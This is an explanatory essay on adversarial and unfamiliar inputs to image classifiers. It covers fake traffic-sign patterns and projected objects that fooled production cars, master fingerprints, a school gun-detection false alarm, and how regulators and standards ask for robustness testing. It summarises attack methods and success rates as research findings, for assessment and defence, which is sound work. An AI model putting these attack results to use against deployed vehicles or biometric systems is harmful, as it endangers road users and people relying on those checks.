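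Sitawarin and colleagues altered 140 logos so that a neural network would classify them as particular traffic signs. The network could recognise 43 types of sign and was right on 98.5% of ordinary test images. It gave the label the researchers intended to 86% of the altered logos when tested on the image files, and to 65% under simulated viewing conditions.

For the road test, the researchers printed two logos and two discs as posters 76 centimetres wide and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h. The network gave the intended label to the logos in 52.5% of frames and to the discs in 96.5%, with an average confidence of about 95% for both. These figures exclude frames in which the software found no sign-like shape. The researchers had also picked posters that did well in simulation, so the figures don't represent typical posters.

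The network also classified unaltered pictures, which nobody had optimised. It gave ordinary logos low confidence on average. It labelled plain coloured discs with high confidence, but the label changed with the brightness and viewing angle. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that a car could ignore objects whose labels keep changing. That would remove many accidental errors of this kind, but not those caused by the optimised posters, which kept the same label from frame to frame.

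Training the network on adversarial traffic signs helped less with logos than with signs. It reduced the share of altered signs that received the attacker's intended label from 54.3% to 2.5%, and the share of altered logos that did so from 85.7% to 11.4%. All of these tests used the researchers' own software, not the system in a production car.

### What cars store after a detection

A car's software can filter out brief errors by waiting for several matching video frames, but some production cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed real signs to four parked cars from model years 2023 and 2024 for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign for up to a minute and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were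 there, in every run.

This memory has opposite effects on false signs and hidden ones. A false sign has to succeed only once on the approach, whereas someone hiding a real sign has to succeed every time the car could detect it. If the chance of success is $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

$$P(\text{false sign registers}) = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and ten moments, the first probability is 99.9% and the second is 0.1%. Successive views of the same poster are not independent, so the real difference is probably smaller, but the first probability is still higher. A design that makes the car less likely to miss a stop sign also makes it more likely to register a false one.

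### Tests on production cars

Wang and colleagues discovered this memory while investigating why published methods for hiding signs had mostly failed on the same four cars. They had put printed patterns on real stop signs and speed limit signs and tried 30 combinations of car, sign and method, three times each. Only two combinations worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. That is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the patterns were tested on networks other than those used to make them. The team ran the tests at 8 km/h on an empty car park roof. Because the tests used altered real signs, they are only indirect evidence about fooling images, but they show that success on research networks can be a poor predictor of success on cars.

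False signs were much more successful in a later test. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw patterns that a sign detector accepts as signs, such as a speed limit sign with a robot in place of the number. When they asked 121 people whether the pictures contained a real sign, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

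Two production cars drove past printed versions of constructed patterns ten times in each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed the false sign, which was a 5 km/h limit in one car and a children's crossing in the other. This is the strongest evidence so far that a commercial system can mistake a constructed pattern for a traffic sign. But the observer in the back seat watched only the display, so the test does not show whether either car would have braked.

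In the researchers' simulator tests, the car made an unnecessary stop in all ten runs with their stop sign pattern and in none with three older kinds of pattern. They attribute the difference to detection range. A research detector recognised their pattern from as far as 30 metres away, but it recognised one of the older patterns only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision.

Lighting affected the results for one sign but had little effect on the other. The table shows the share of outdoor video frames in which the detector that was used to design the patterns reported the false sign.

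| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues' stop sign patterns also worked on detectors not used to design them. In a digital test, an older noise-like pattern succeeded 98.6% of the time on its own detector but only about 5% on average on seven others, while the stop sign patterns averaged about 83% on seven detectors they were not designed on. This matches the digital searches, where evolved patterns with recognisable parts transferred between networks more often than noise shaped by one network's gradients.

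Many of the new patterns keep part of a real sign, such as its outline or colours, so the detectors were responding to partial evidence. People relied more on the lettering. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people saw a stop sign, while the patterns fooled the detectors 82% of the time. Even when the researchers removed the shape, colour, text and pattern from the description given to the image generator, the resulting images still fooled the detector in 54% of cases and 16% of people. These images are the closest that the road-sign experiments come to fooling images, although the 54% figure comes from simulation, not from tests in a car.

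One defence, NutNet, cut the patterns' success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine signs but let the patterns through 83% of the time.

### Projected objects and the other sensors

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether cars act on objects that have no depth. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, and the car braked from 29 to 23 km/h. In another test, the same model stopped in the middle of a road after a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a video advertisement (the team has also reported the duration as 500 milliseconds). A Mobileye 630 driver-assistance unit issued false notifications for projected road signs. When the researchers varied the duration of a projected stop sign, the Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than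 416 milliseconds. *bAdvertisement* (2022) adapts the idea to printed advertisements, with signs that a driver would probably not notice.

People recognise the projected pedestrian too, so these projections are not fooling images. The software correctly identifies what the picture shows but wrongly treats it as a real pedestrian. The tests show that a false detection by the camera can be enough to make a real car brake. They date from around 2020, and newer cars and software may respond differently.

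The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a projection. Nassi and colleagues believe that it braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes even if only the camera detects something. For example, if a camera misses 1% of real pedestrians and radar independently misses 5%, a car that brakes when either sensor detects someone will miss 0.05% of pedestrians but brake for every projection that fools the camera. A car that brakes only when both do will ignore most projections but miss nearly 6% of pedestrians. Extra sensors therefore protect against false detections only if they can override the camera, which also makes the car more likely to hit someone.

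Other sensors give even less protection against false road signs. Only the camera can read a sign, as Sitawarin and colleagues point out, though other sensors might show that the sign does not fit its surroundings. Radar or a laser scanner would detect a poster on a pole as a flat object at about the right height, which is consistent with the camera's mistake. A stored map could show that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is wrong, but a car cannot ignore every sign missing from its map, because roadworks bring temporary ones. Both checks fail when a false sign is physically present and plausible for its location.

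Nassi and colleagues also built a detector for projected objects that uses only the camera. Four small networks assess the object's light, surroundings, surface and depth, and a further step combines the results. In their tests, the detector had a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. It relies on differences between projections and solid objects, so it might not reject a printed poster, which is as solid as a real sign. The researchers expect communication between vehicles to reduce the opportunities for projection attacks without eliminating them.

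### Unknown objects on the road

A more ordinary risk is an object missing from the training data, such as lost cargo or an animal. Road benchmarks test detection of such objects pixel by pixel. The network gives each pixel one of a fixed set of labels, such as road, car or building, and a detector flags pixels that seem to fit none of them. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reviews five such benchmarks made from two-dimensional images and a newer three-dimensional one.

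*OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods on two parts of the Fishyscapes benchmark. Static has objects pasted into street scenes, and Lost & Found has real objects placed on roads. Average precision summarises the share of flagged pixels that are unknown, across all thresholds. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown ones.

| Method | Average precision, Static | False alarms, Static | Average precision, Lost & Found | False alarms, Lost & Found |
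|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 26.8% | 23.3% | 40.3% | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.4% | 11.7% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| SML | 66.7% | 12.1% | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| PEBAL | 92.1% | 1.5% | 58.8% | 4.8% |
| RPL | 92.5% | 0.9% | 70.6% | 2.5% |

On Static, confidence had an AUROC of 93.1% but an average precision of only 26.8%. AUROC looks better because it doesn't account for how rare the unknown pixels are. If a lost box covers 5,000 of a street image's 2.1 million pixels, then at the confidence threshold that flags 95% of the box, only about 1% of all flagged pixels belong to the box. With RPL, about 21% do.

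SML, which rescales the largest logit, did far better than confidence on pasted objects but far worse on real ones. At least for this method, success on artificial test objects is therefore a poor predictor of success on real debris.

Differences between methods are also large on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images of unusual objects on roads. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists an average precision of 95.2% and a false-alarm rate of 2.1% for the best method. The corresponding figures for a large pretrained model with no extra training for the task were 50.0% and 61.6%. Because the set is so small, a few difficult scenes could change these figures noticeably.

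The objects in these benchmarks are unfamiliar, but nobody optimised them to get a high score, so a method that detects a lost box may still accept a printed pattern designed to pass as a sign. The results also do not carry over to trains or aircraft, because their cameras record different backgrounds from different distances, and the software has to recognise different objects.

### Master fingerprints

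The synthetic master fingerprint is the clearest case in security screening of an input built to get a high score. A fingerprint system accepts a new print if its similarity to a stored one is above a threshold. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, searched for single prints that pass this test for many people.

Bontrager and colleagues first trained an image generator on real fingerprints. An evolutionary search then adjusted the generator's input numbers, keeping changes that made a fingerprint recogniser match the resulting print to more people. The final prints matched far more people than prints from earlier methods did. Freiberger and colleagues used the same principle to search for one image that matches many captions.

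Unlike the search for high-scoring static, this search stays close to the data because its generator produces only pictures that resemble fingerprints. Some real fingerprints also match many people by chance, as Bontrager and colleagues explain. Master prints are therefore synthetic inputs that receive undeserved high scores, but they provide little evidence about how a recogniser responds to meaningless patterns. To use one against a door lock, an attacker would also need a physical copy that the sensor accepts.

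A single print is unlikely to match everyone, so *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) describes searches for sets of prints that together match as many people as possible in a limited number of attempts. Five prints that each match 5% of users would together match 25% if they all matched different people, but only 5% if they all matched the same people. The 2022 method rewards prints that match people the set doesn't already match, and its sets performed much better than prints evolved one at a time.

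### A snack bag and a gun alert

On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after software flagged a possible firearm. The student, Taki Allen, had been eating crisps. The software, Omnilert, searches images from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble guns.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school. That officer called the local station, and the first responding officer arrived at 7:23.

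An investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the software had responded to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, not to the bag alone, The Baltimore Banner reported. A company spokesperson had instead pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. On either account, the software misclassified ordinary objects filmed by an ordinary camera. The case is not direct evidence about fooling images, because the input was not synthetic and a hand holding a snack is a common sight in schools.

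Four students sued the company, the county and others in November 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the complaint alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If the allegation is right, the software made a high-confidence error, although its score was well below the 99% scores in the laboratory.

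According to the inspector general's figures, the company's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts it passed to the school district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required such a call.

Some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so these figures do not mean that the software was wrong more than 99% of the time. But if the scores were calibrated, nine in ten alerts with a score of 90% would involve a gun. That is hard to reconcile with these figures unless most of the other alerts had much lower scores.

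The human review caught the mistake within two minutes, but armed officers still arrived. The inspector general found that a person who enlarged the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. As with the cars, the physical outcome depended on both the classification and what happened afterward.

Weeks later, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county, and officers found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. It is unclear what object triggered the alert, so the type of false alarm is unknown.

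Matthews also reports a lawsuit over the opposite error by the same software. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing the company, alleging that the system failed to detect the attacker's handgun. No court has established this. If the allegation is true, the system failed to recognise a familiar object, perhaps because of the camera's position, the lighting or the distance. Raising the alert threshold to prevent false alarms like the one at Kenwood would make such misses more likely.

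### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Investigators have traced no known accident to a fooling image. In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues wrote that the kinds of attack researchers had proposed against driver-assistance systems had not yet appeared outside research. That statement is nearly seven years old and predates the tests in which constructed patterns fooled two production cars.

The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A projected image leaves nothing at the scene, and someone can take down a poster in a minute. After a sudden stop, investigators could identify a fooling image only if the car had kept the camera frames and a record of what its software detected in them.

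## What a reliability assessment can and cannot establish

Developers usually support a claim of reliability with a classifier's error rate on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. If those examples are independent draws from one source, the result limits the error rate on further draws from the same source. With a true error rate of $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate at the 95% level:

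$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No errors in 30,000 tests gives a limit of about 1 in 10,000, and a single error raises the limit to about 1 in 6,300. (The 95% describes the test procedure and has nothing to do with the classifier's own confidence.)

How tightly a test can bound the error rate depends on how many of its inputs are independent. A car camera that films 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but each frame closely resembles the one before. If those minutes contain 50 separate scenes, the evidence is closer to 50 tests than to 30,000, and even if the classifier makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 6%.

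The rule needs no information about how the classifier works. Another approach derives a limit from the size of the training set and the flexibility of the model. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, discusses both approaches in guidance that asks developers for a quantified limit of this kind. One classic result uses the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which a family of models can give every possible combination of labels. With $N$ training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rates in training and in service differ by less than

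$$\sqrt{\frac{d \log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For a VC dimension of one million, 1.3 million training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.86. A network with no training errors could still misclassify 86% of new images and be within the guarantee. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime.

### Inputs from another source

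Neither kind of limit covers inputs from a different source. If a share $u$ of the inputs a system receives is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is

$$(1-u)\,e_{\text{familiar}} + u\,e_{\text{unfamiliar}}.$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 in 10,000 familiar inputs and every unfamiliar one, and 1 in 1,000 inputs is unfamiliar. Its overall error rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and ten of those eleven errors come from kinds of input that the test set did not contain.

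A test set drawn from actual use, including unusual inputs, still provides limited evidence about how a classifier handles unfamiliar ones. If about one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 of them. Even if the classifier made no errors on those 30, the test would show only that its error rate on such inputs is probably below about 10%. If the developers discard blurred or unlabelled images before testing, they may lose even those 30.

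A calibration result also holds only for the mix of inputs on which it was measured. Suppose a classifier gives 99% confidence to 10,000 familiar images and labels 9,900 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence. If it also gives 99% confidence to 200 images of things that belong to none of its classes, the share of correct labels at that confidence falls to 97%. With 5,000 such images instead of 200, perhaps from a faulty camera, the share falls to 66%, although the classifier has not changed. A rule that accepts any label with at least 99% confidence would have error rates of 1%, 3% and 34% in these three cases. Raising the threshold helps only if unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence than familiar ones.

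A very low error rate also gives little protection against an adversary who searches for errors. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the test error rate was below 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, establishing a rate that low would take 300 million tests without an error, and the system would still not be secure against such an adversary.

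### The realism objection

Meaningless images rarely appear in ordinary use, so a developer with limited time might do better to work on ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues made a related argument about research on small adversarial changes, which many papers justified with the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car has to handle missing signs anyway.

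In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make an ordinary mistake. Any classifier with a non-zero error rate is open to this attack, and a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes the attack more likely to succeed.

This trade-off has a break-even point. Suppose a defence adds $c$ errors per 100 ordinary inputs and prevents $g$ errors per 100 attacked inputs. It reduces the total number of errors only if the share of attacked inputs is greater than

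$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, ACET, which trains a network against optimised noise, raised the test error on CIFAR-10 from 5.8% to 6.9%. Even if ACET prevented every error on optimised noise, total errors would fall only if such noise made up more than 1 in 92 inputs, far more than a clinic or a car is likely to receive. If each error on noise did as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the break-even point would drop to about 1 in 9,000. In Hein and colleagues' own experiment, however, ACET slightly reduced the ordinary error rate, so this trade-off did not arise.

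Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation, in which a defence against small changes to inputs was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Replies to the objection

The stop-sign argument is weaker when applied to fooling images than to small changes to real inputs. Gilmer and colleagues criticised researchers for assuming that attackers must start from a real input and keep it almost unchanged. Fooling images belong to a category that Gilmer and colleagues consider realistic, in which the attacker can submit any input. Their example is a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. They also mention experiments with audio that people cannot understand but voice assistants interpret as commands, much like a fooling image.

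Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors and a co-author of the early noise experiments, disagreed with the others about how to count errors. The others argued that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. For example, the images produced by a single gradient step occupy no volume, so random sampling would never find one, but an attacker can make them at will.

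Goodfellow seems to be right about attackers who can choose their inputs. For every class, SPOOF found an image that a vision transformer classified confidently, regardless of how rare such images are among random pictures. The others' reasoning fits accidental inputs, where the frequency of such images matters.

An assessment that uses only a stored set of fooling images tests the easier case for the defender, in which the attacker has to commit to a method first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender can then collect samples and train on them. If the attacker moves second and can query the finished model, no fixed set of samples represents the attack. This helps explain why networks trained on old fooling images still failed when researchers repeated the search.

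Faults and misuse also produce unfamiliar inputs without an attacker. Hospitals receive misfiled X-rays and patients with diseases a classifier has no label for, but they are unlikely to receive static evolved to fool it. Testing on static is a poor substitute for testing on realistic unfamiliar inputs, because methods that reduced confidence on noise often had little effect on real photographs.

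Constructed images can also show which evidence a model responds to, such as repeated buttons rather than a whole remote control. For safety, this is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses, which developers still have to check on real images. Researchers used only real photographs to find that skin classifiers did badly on crusted moles.

The objection is most convincing for a system that has a controlled supply of inputs and that nobody would gain from fooling, such as a machine that sorts almonds under fixed lights. The unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive are stones, glass and camera faults, and its developers can photograph or simulate all of them. The objection is least convincing for phone locks, content filters and image search engines, because strangers can submit whatever they like and try again after each failure.

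Traffic signs fall in between. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it, and one who wants them to stop for no reason can put up an accurate copy. A constructed pattern has one advantage over the copy, which is that drivers are less likely to recognise it as a sign.

### The parts of a safety argument

No single test covers all of these risks, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case for a classifier that may receive unfamiliar inputs needs at least five parts.

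| Part | What it has to establish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The conditions and inputs for which the system is meant | Limits that staff or software can check before classification, and test results across the whole domain |
| Input checks | Most inputs outside the domain never reach the classifier | Detection rate for each kind of unfamiliar input, and the share of valid inputs rejected |
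| Behaviour outside the domain | The harm from inputs that pass the checks is tolerable | Labels and confidence for each kind of unfamiliar input, and results of searches with a stated number of queries |
| Fallback | A person or another system can handle the rejected inputs in time | Number of cases it can take, its own error rate, and a plan for overload |
| Monitoring in use | The other four parts remain true | Records of inputs and outputs, later outcomes, and reviews of randomly chosen accepted cases |

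Testers usually describe the operating domain with parameters such as light, distance and weather. Ten parameters with five levels each give 9,765,625 combinations, too many to test. Under EASA's guidance, tests should cover every combination of levels for each pair of parameters, which here means 1,125 combinations. Even testing all 9,765,625 would not show how the classifier responds to an image of static, because static has no weather and shows no object at any distance.

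Input checks that cover only ranges have a similar gap. Every pixel in a picture of static can have a valid value, and the picture's average brightness can be normal. EASA therefore asks for systems that monitor both the range and the distribution of their inputs. Ranges are easy to check, but checking the distribution requires an OOD detector, with all the weaknesses found in tests of such detectors.

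Tests of behaviour outside the domain need a separate sample for each kind of input. If a classifier makes no confident errors on 300 blurred images, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its rate of confident errors for that kind of blur, at 95% confidence, but no limit for black frames. Optimised images have no natural source to sample from, so testers should report how many queries the search made and how often it succeeded. Such images may exist even if the search fails, and a mathematical bound like CCU's can rule them out only within the region it covers.

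### A skin-lesion classifier

If a group of clinics uses a classifier for eight kinds of skin lesion, like those in the 2019 competition, its developers have to define the operating domain by things that staff can check beforehand. These include the camera model, the lighting, the patient's age and whether the picture shows a single lesion in focus. The clinics could not apply a definition that limited the domain to images of those eight conditions, because they use the classifier to find out which condition a patient has. Scars and eczema will meet many definitions based on these checks, so the developers have to treat them as expected inputs even though the classifier has no label for them.

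Ordinary software can first check that a file is attached, belongs to the right patient and comes from an approved camera. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can then look for unfamiliar content. Its developers should measure its detection rate separately for scars, inflamed skin, infections, blurred pictures, black frames and photographs of unrelated subjects.

Suppose the clinics send 1,200 images a week and a quarter of them show conditions outside the list, the same share as in the competition. The table compares two invented thresholds for the detector.

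| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images rejected | 45 of 900 (5%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Unfamiliar images rejected | 120 of 300 (40%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Total for review | 165 | 630 |
| Review time at 5 minutes each | 14 hours | 53 hours |
| Unfamiliar images accepted | 180 | 30 |

If the clinics have 20 hours of a dermatologist's time each week, they can review 240 images, which rules out the strict threshold. The lenient one lets through 180 unfamiliar images a week, and if the classifier labelled 47% of them as cancer, as the best competition entries did, it would produce about 85 false cancer labels. The detector's AUROC would not reveal this problem. The developers would have to find a better detector, pay for more review or show that the clinics can tolerate the false labels.

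The lenient threshold leaves room for 75 more reviews a week. If a smeared lens sent the dermatologist another 100 images in a week, that would be too many, so the clinics need a rule for overload. The safe rule is to handle the extra patients as if there were no classifier. The reviewer may also need to see the patient in person, because the dermatologists in the competition study missed most of the conditions the classifiers had not been trained on.

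Monitoring would soon detect the smeared lens because rejections would jump, but it would miss confident errors because those images pass the checks. To find those errors, the clinics have to review a random sample of accepted images and compare the labels with later diagnoses. If they reviewed ten images a week for a year and found no serious errors, that would suggest a serious error rate of at most about 1 in 170 among accepted images.

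Optimised images matter less in this case, because only clinic staff can submit pictures and they have little reason to try to fool the classifier. In a public phone app, the same classifier would also receive pictures of pets, carpets and tattoos, so its developers would need to test it on these.

### What the law requires of medical devices

This classifier would probably count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text adopted in 2024, reproduced in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

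Article 15 also requires protection, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits fooling images. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it prescribes no test on inputs outside the operating domain. A developer could therefore argue over which unfamiliar inputs to test, how many to use and what pass mark to set.

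These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment have until 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in products under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028, the date that would normally apply to a medical device. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

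In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The guidance would not be binding even in its final form. Its advice on validation focuses on data that represent the intended patients and conditions of use. Tests on other inputs would fall mainly under its advice on risk management and cybersecurity, which covers inputs crafted to deceive a model. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, meaning that the agency will publish it if resources permit.

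Developers may also want to retrain a classifier on the unfamiliar images that monitoring turns up. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how to get planned changes authorised in advance. The plan should require repeating the tests on unfamiliar inputs after each update, because retraining on one kind of unfamiliar input may not improve the classifier's performance on others.

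### What vehicle and aviation guidance requires

Vehicle standards deal more directly with unforeseen situations. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate, for example when a camera misreads an unusual object such as a sofa on a motorway. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, such as a poster designed to fool the car. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires developers to look for hazardous ones that nobody has yet identified.

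ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of analysis to the machine-learned parts of a car, including their training data, testing and monitoring. It treats inputs unlike the training data as a possible cause of unsafe outputs. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, was first published in 2020 and requires a safety case that addresses what happens when a vehicle leaves its operating domain. UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so two developers could meet it with different tests. None of the three documents is itself a law.

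Aviation has the clearest request for tests on unfamiliar inputs. In the second issue of its guidance concept paper (March 2024), EASA asks developers to verify a trained model's robustness with three groups of test cases: rare conditions within the operating domain, such as snow and fog; out-of-distribution inputs; and "adversarial" cases, which the requirements do not describe but which may still affect the system's behaviour. EASA suggests that developers could find adversarial cases with optimisation programs that imitate an attacker.

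The guidance requires the out-of-distribution tests to be repeated on the final version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, but its list for that stage does not mention adversarial cases. This is a gap, because changes such as lower numerical precision can alter which optimised images fool the classifier. The guidance also does not specify how many unfamiliar inputs to test or what share of failures to accept.

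EASA has separate objectives for monitoring a model's confidence and for monitoring whether its inputs belong to the operating domain. The separation is sensible because a fooling image classified with 99% confidence would pass the first check, and only the second could stop it.

The guidance is not yet binding, and the rules are still changing. EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, after proposing detailed specifications for AI in aviation in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The agency says it proposed the specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so they could turn that article's general duty of robustness into specific requirements for aircraft.

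The 2024 guidance also asks for recordings that let investigators reconstruct a system's inputs and outputs in the period before an accident.
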